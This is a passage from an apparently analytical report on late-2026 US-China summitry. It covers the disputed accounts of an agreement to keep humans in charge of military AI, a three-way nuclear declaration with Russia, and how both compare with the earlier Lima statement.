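| Washington, September 2026 | The development of AI | No | Xi, in his opening remarks |
| Shenzhen, November 2026, Chinese readout | AI in general | No | Xi |
| Shenzhen, November 2026, American account | "Major military actions" | No | Bessent, in a television interview |

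There is no known Chinese confirmation of Bessent's version. The readout does not contradict him, since a government that wants AI to stay under human control would be unlikely to object to human involvement in major attacks. China had also been asking for human control of weapon systems since at least March 2024. Trump gave Bessent some support in vaguer terms, saying that he and Xi had agreed guardrails for AI were good, according to The Korea Times' *Trump, Xi and Putin release 'peace declaration' from unprecedented summit* (2026), another Reuters story. This was a considerable change from two months earlier, when Trump had wanted to leave AI exactly where it was.

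Most likely, the presidents did talk about keeping humans in charge, and Xi said something that Bessent could fairly describe as agreement. It is much less certain that Beijing thinks it made a commitment about military operations. The public American and Chinese accounts of the Lima meeting contained the same clause, but the only source for the military part of the Shenzhen account is Bessent, whose department does not run the armed forces. The White House had also already announced an agreement with China on what to call AI, which China ignored.

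On the day of the interview, the White House issued its fact sheet on the Asian trip, *President Trump Brings Home Billions in Economic Growth and Strengthens America’s Security* (2026). Eight days later, *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI* (Udinmwen, 2026) reported that neither side had explained how the understanding would work. Neither side had explained how the Lima statement would work either, but its wording was at least settled.

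As at Lima, Washington made no known concession on chips in exchange for the agreement it described. On 16 November, three days before the meeting, the Commerce Department moved to tighten China's access to advanced AI chips, including those that Chinese companies can rent in overseas data centres. Bessent said the agreement on military AI had nothing to do with the competition over chips. Beijing had rejected a similar argument from Sullivan about nuclear danger in 2023, but in Shenzhen Xi was at least willing to discuss AI safety in the same week as new chip restrictions.

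### The declaration with Russia

Nuclear weapons came up at a different meeting that afternoon, when Xi hosted Trump and Russian President Vladimir Putin for the first summit of the three countries' leaders. In a joint declaration, they reaffirmed that a nuclear war "cannot be won and must never be fought". They also promised to "conduct a dialogue on reducing nuclear risks" and on preventing the spread of nuclear weapons, but gave no date.

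The first phrase dates from 1985, when Ronald Reagan and the Soviet leader Mikhail Gorbachev endorsed it. The Arms Control Association's *China, Russia, U.S. to Discuss Nuclear Risk Reduction* (2026) points out that the five established nuclear powers reaffirmed it in January 2022, shortly before Russia's full-scale invasion of Ukraine. That history is a reason not to expect much from repeating the phrase.

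The three governments were looking for uncontroversial things to say about nuclear weapons, and they repeated a sentence that was 41 years old. Washington and Beijing had already accepted a newer one, the Lima statement, but neither the Arms Control Association nor Reuters reports anything in the declaration about human control or AI. According to the association, the declaration's other main points are unrelated to nuclear arms control: reform of the United Nations, more production of petroleum products, and criticism of the International Criminal Court, which has issued a warrant for Putin's arrest.

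Russia may be part of the reason, since a declaration by three leaders needs the consent of all three and, by Sullivan's account, Russia had resisted such language before. It is just as possible that nobody proposed the sentence. The U.S. officials who had worked on it had been out of government for almost two years, and Chinese officials had hardly mentioned it even in the weeks after Lima.

The declaration set out no steps for limiting arsenals or managing nuclear risks. Putin told reporters that it had no ambitious goals and that nobody would be forced to comply with it. Daryl Kimball, who directs the Arms Control Association, called the old phrase "positive" but said, "We need much more than rhetoric."

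The promise of a dialogue still has some value. China and the United States had last met on nuclear arms control in November 2023. In 2026 their officials had only talked quietly, on the sidelines of international gatherings, about American allegations that China had resumed nuclear testing. The United States had also broken off strategic stability talks with Russia after the invasion of Ukraine. Wang Yi said the three countries would stay in contact at working level. If those officials do meet, the United States and China will have their first forum since Biden's presidency for questions such as what human control requires.

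Small signs suggest that Beijing had become more flexible about such talks. Xi said that "every effort must be made to prevent nuclear war", according to The Straits Times' *Trump, Xi and Putin conclude historic summit* (2026). He also called for the eventual destruction of all nuclear weapons, an old Chinese position. But he left out another old position, that China will not take part in arms control until the United States and Russia have made deep cuts. The Arms Control Association noticed the omission, which may have been a host's courtesy.

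Trump's account suggests that China has not given up the demand. He told Fox News that morning that China was "going hot and heavy on building nuclear weapons" and that he would love it to stop. He said the Chinese ask whether he would cut 2,000 American weapons in return. It is unclear whether he was describing a real proposal or imagining one. A cut that size would leave the United States with about 1,700 usable warheads, still almost three times China's estimated stockpile. Trump said that a country needs only about ten, but that deep cuts would be hard for him to make. Reuters found that the declaration did not mention negotiations on the three-way treaty he has wanted since his first term.

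### Compared with what Sullivan hoped for

In Lima, Sullivan had hoped the statement would begin work on nuclear risk and AI safety that later officials could continue. Two years later, both subjects were back on the presidents' agenda. There had been more progress on AI, with a dialogue, a November date for its next exchange and a channel for incidents, while on nuclear risk there was only a promise to talk.

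Little evidence connects this to the Lima statement, although it looks somewhat like the progress he wanted. The American fact sheet from Beijing and the two Chinese summaries from Washington and Shenzhen do not mention the statement. The alarm over AI in the summer and autumn of 2026 explains the new dialogue better than the Lima statement does. As for the nuclear declaration, Trump had wanted talks with both rivals since 2019, well before Sullivan proposed anything.

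The Lima statement addressed AI and nuclear weapons together, but in Shenzhen the presidents discussed them in separate meetings, and the public accounts of each meeting don't mention the other subject. Sullivan had wanted harder principles to follow the easy one agreed in Lima, but the one Bessent described would also be easy, with a wider scope and less precise wording.

Trump and Xi had one more chance to put human control of nuclear use in writing before the end of the year. They were due to meet in mid-December at the G20 summit of large economies, which Trump was hosting in Miami. Reuters expected them to deal with unfinished trade business, chiefly proposed tariff cuts on about $30 billion of goods from each side and the future of their tariff truce. Bessent said he was approaching the meeting with "a very realistic point of view". That agenda did not rule out a sentence on human control,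 and officials had prepared the one in Lima without telling reporters.
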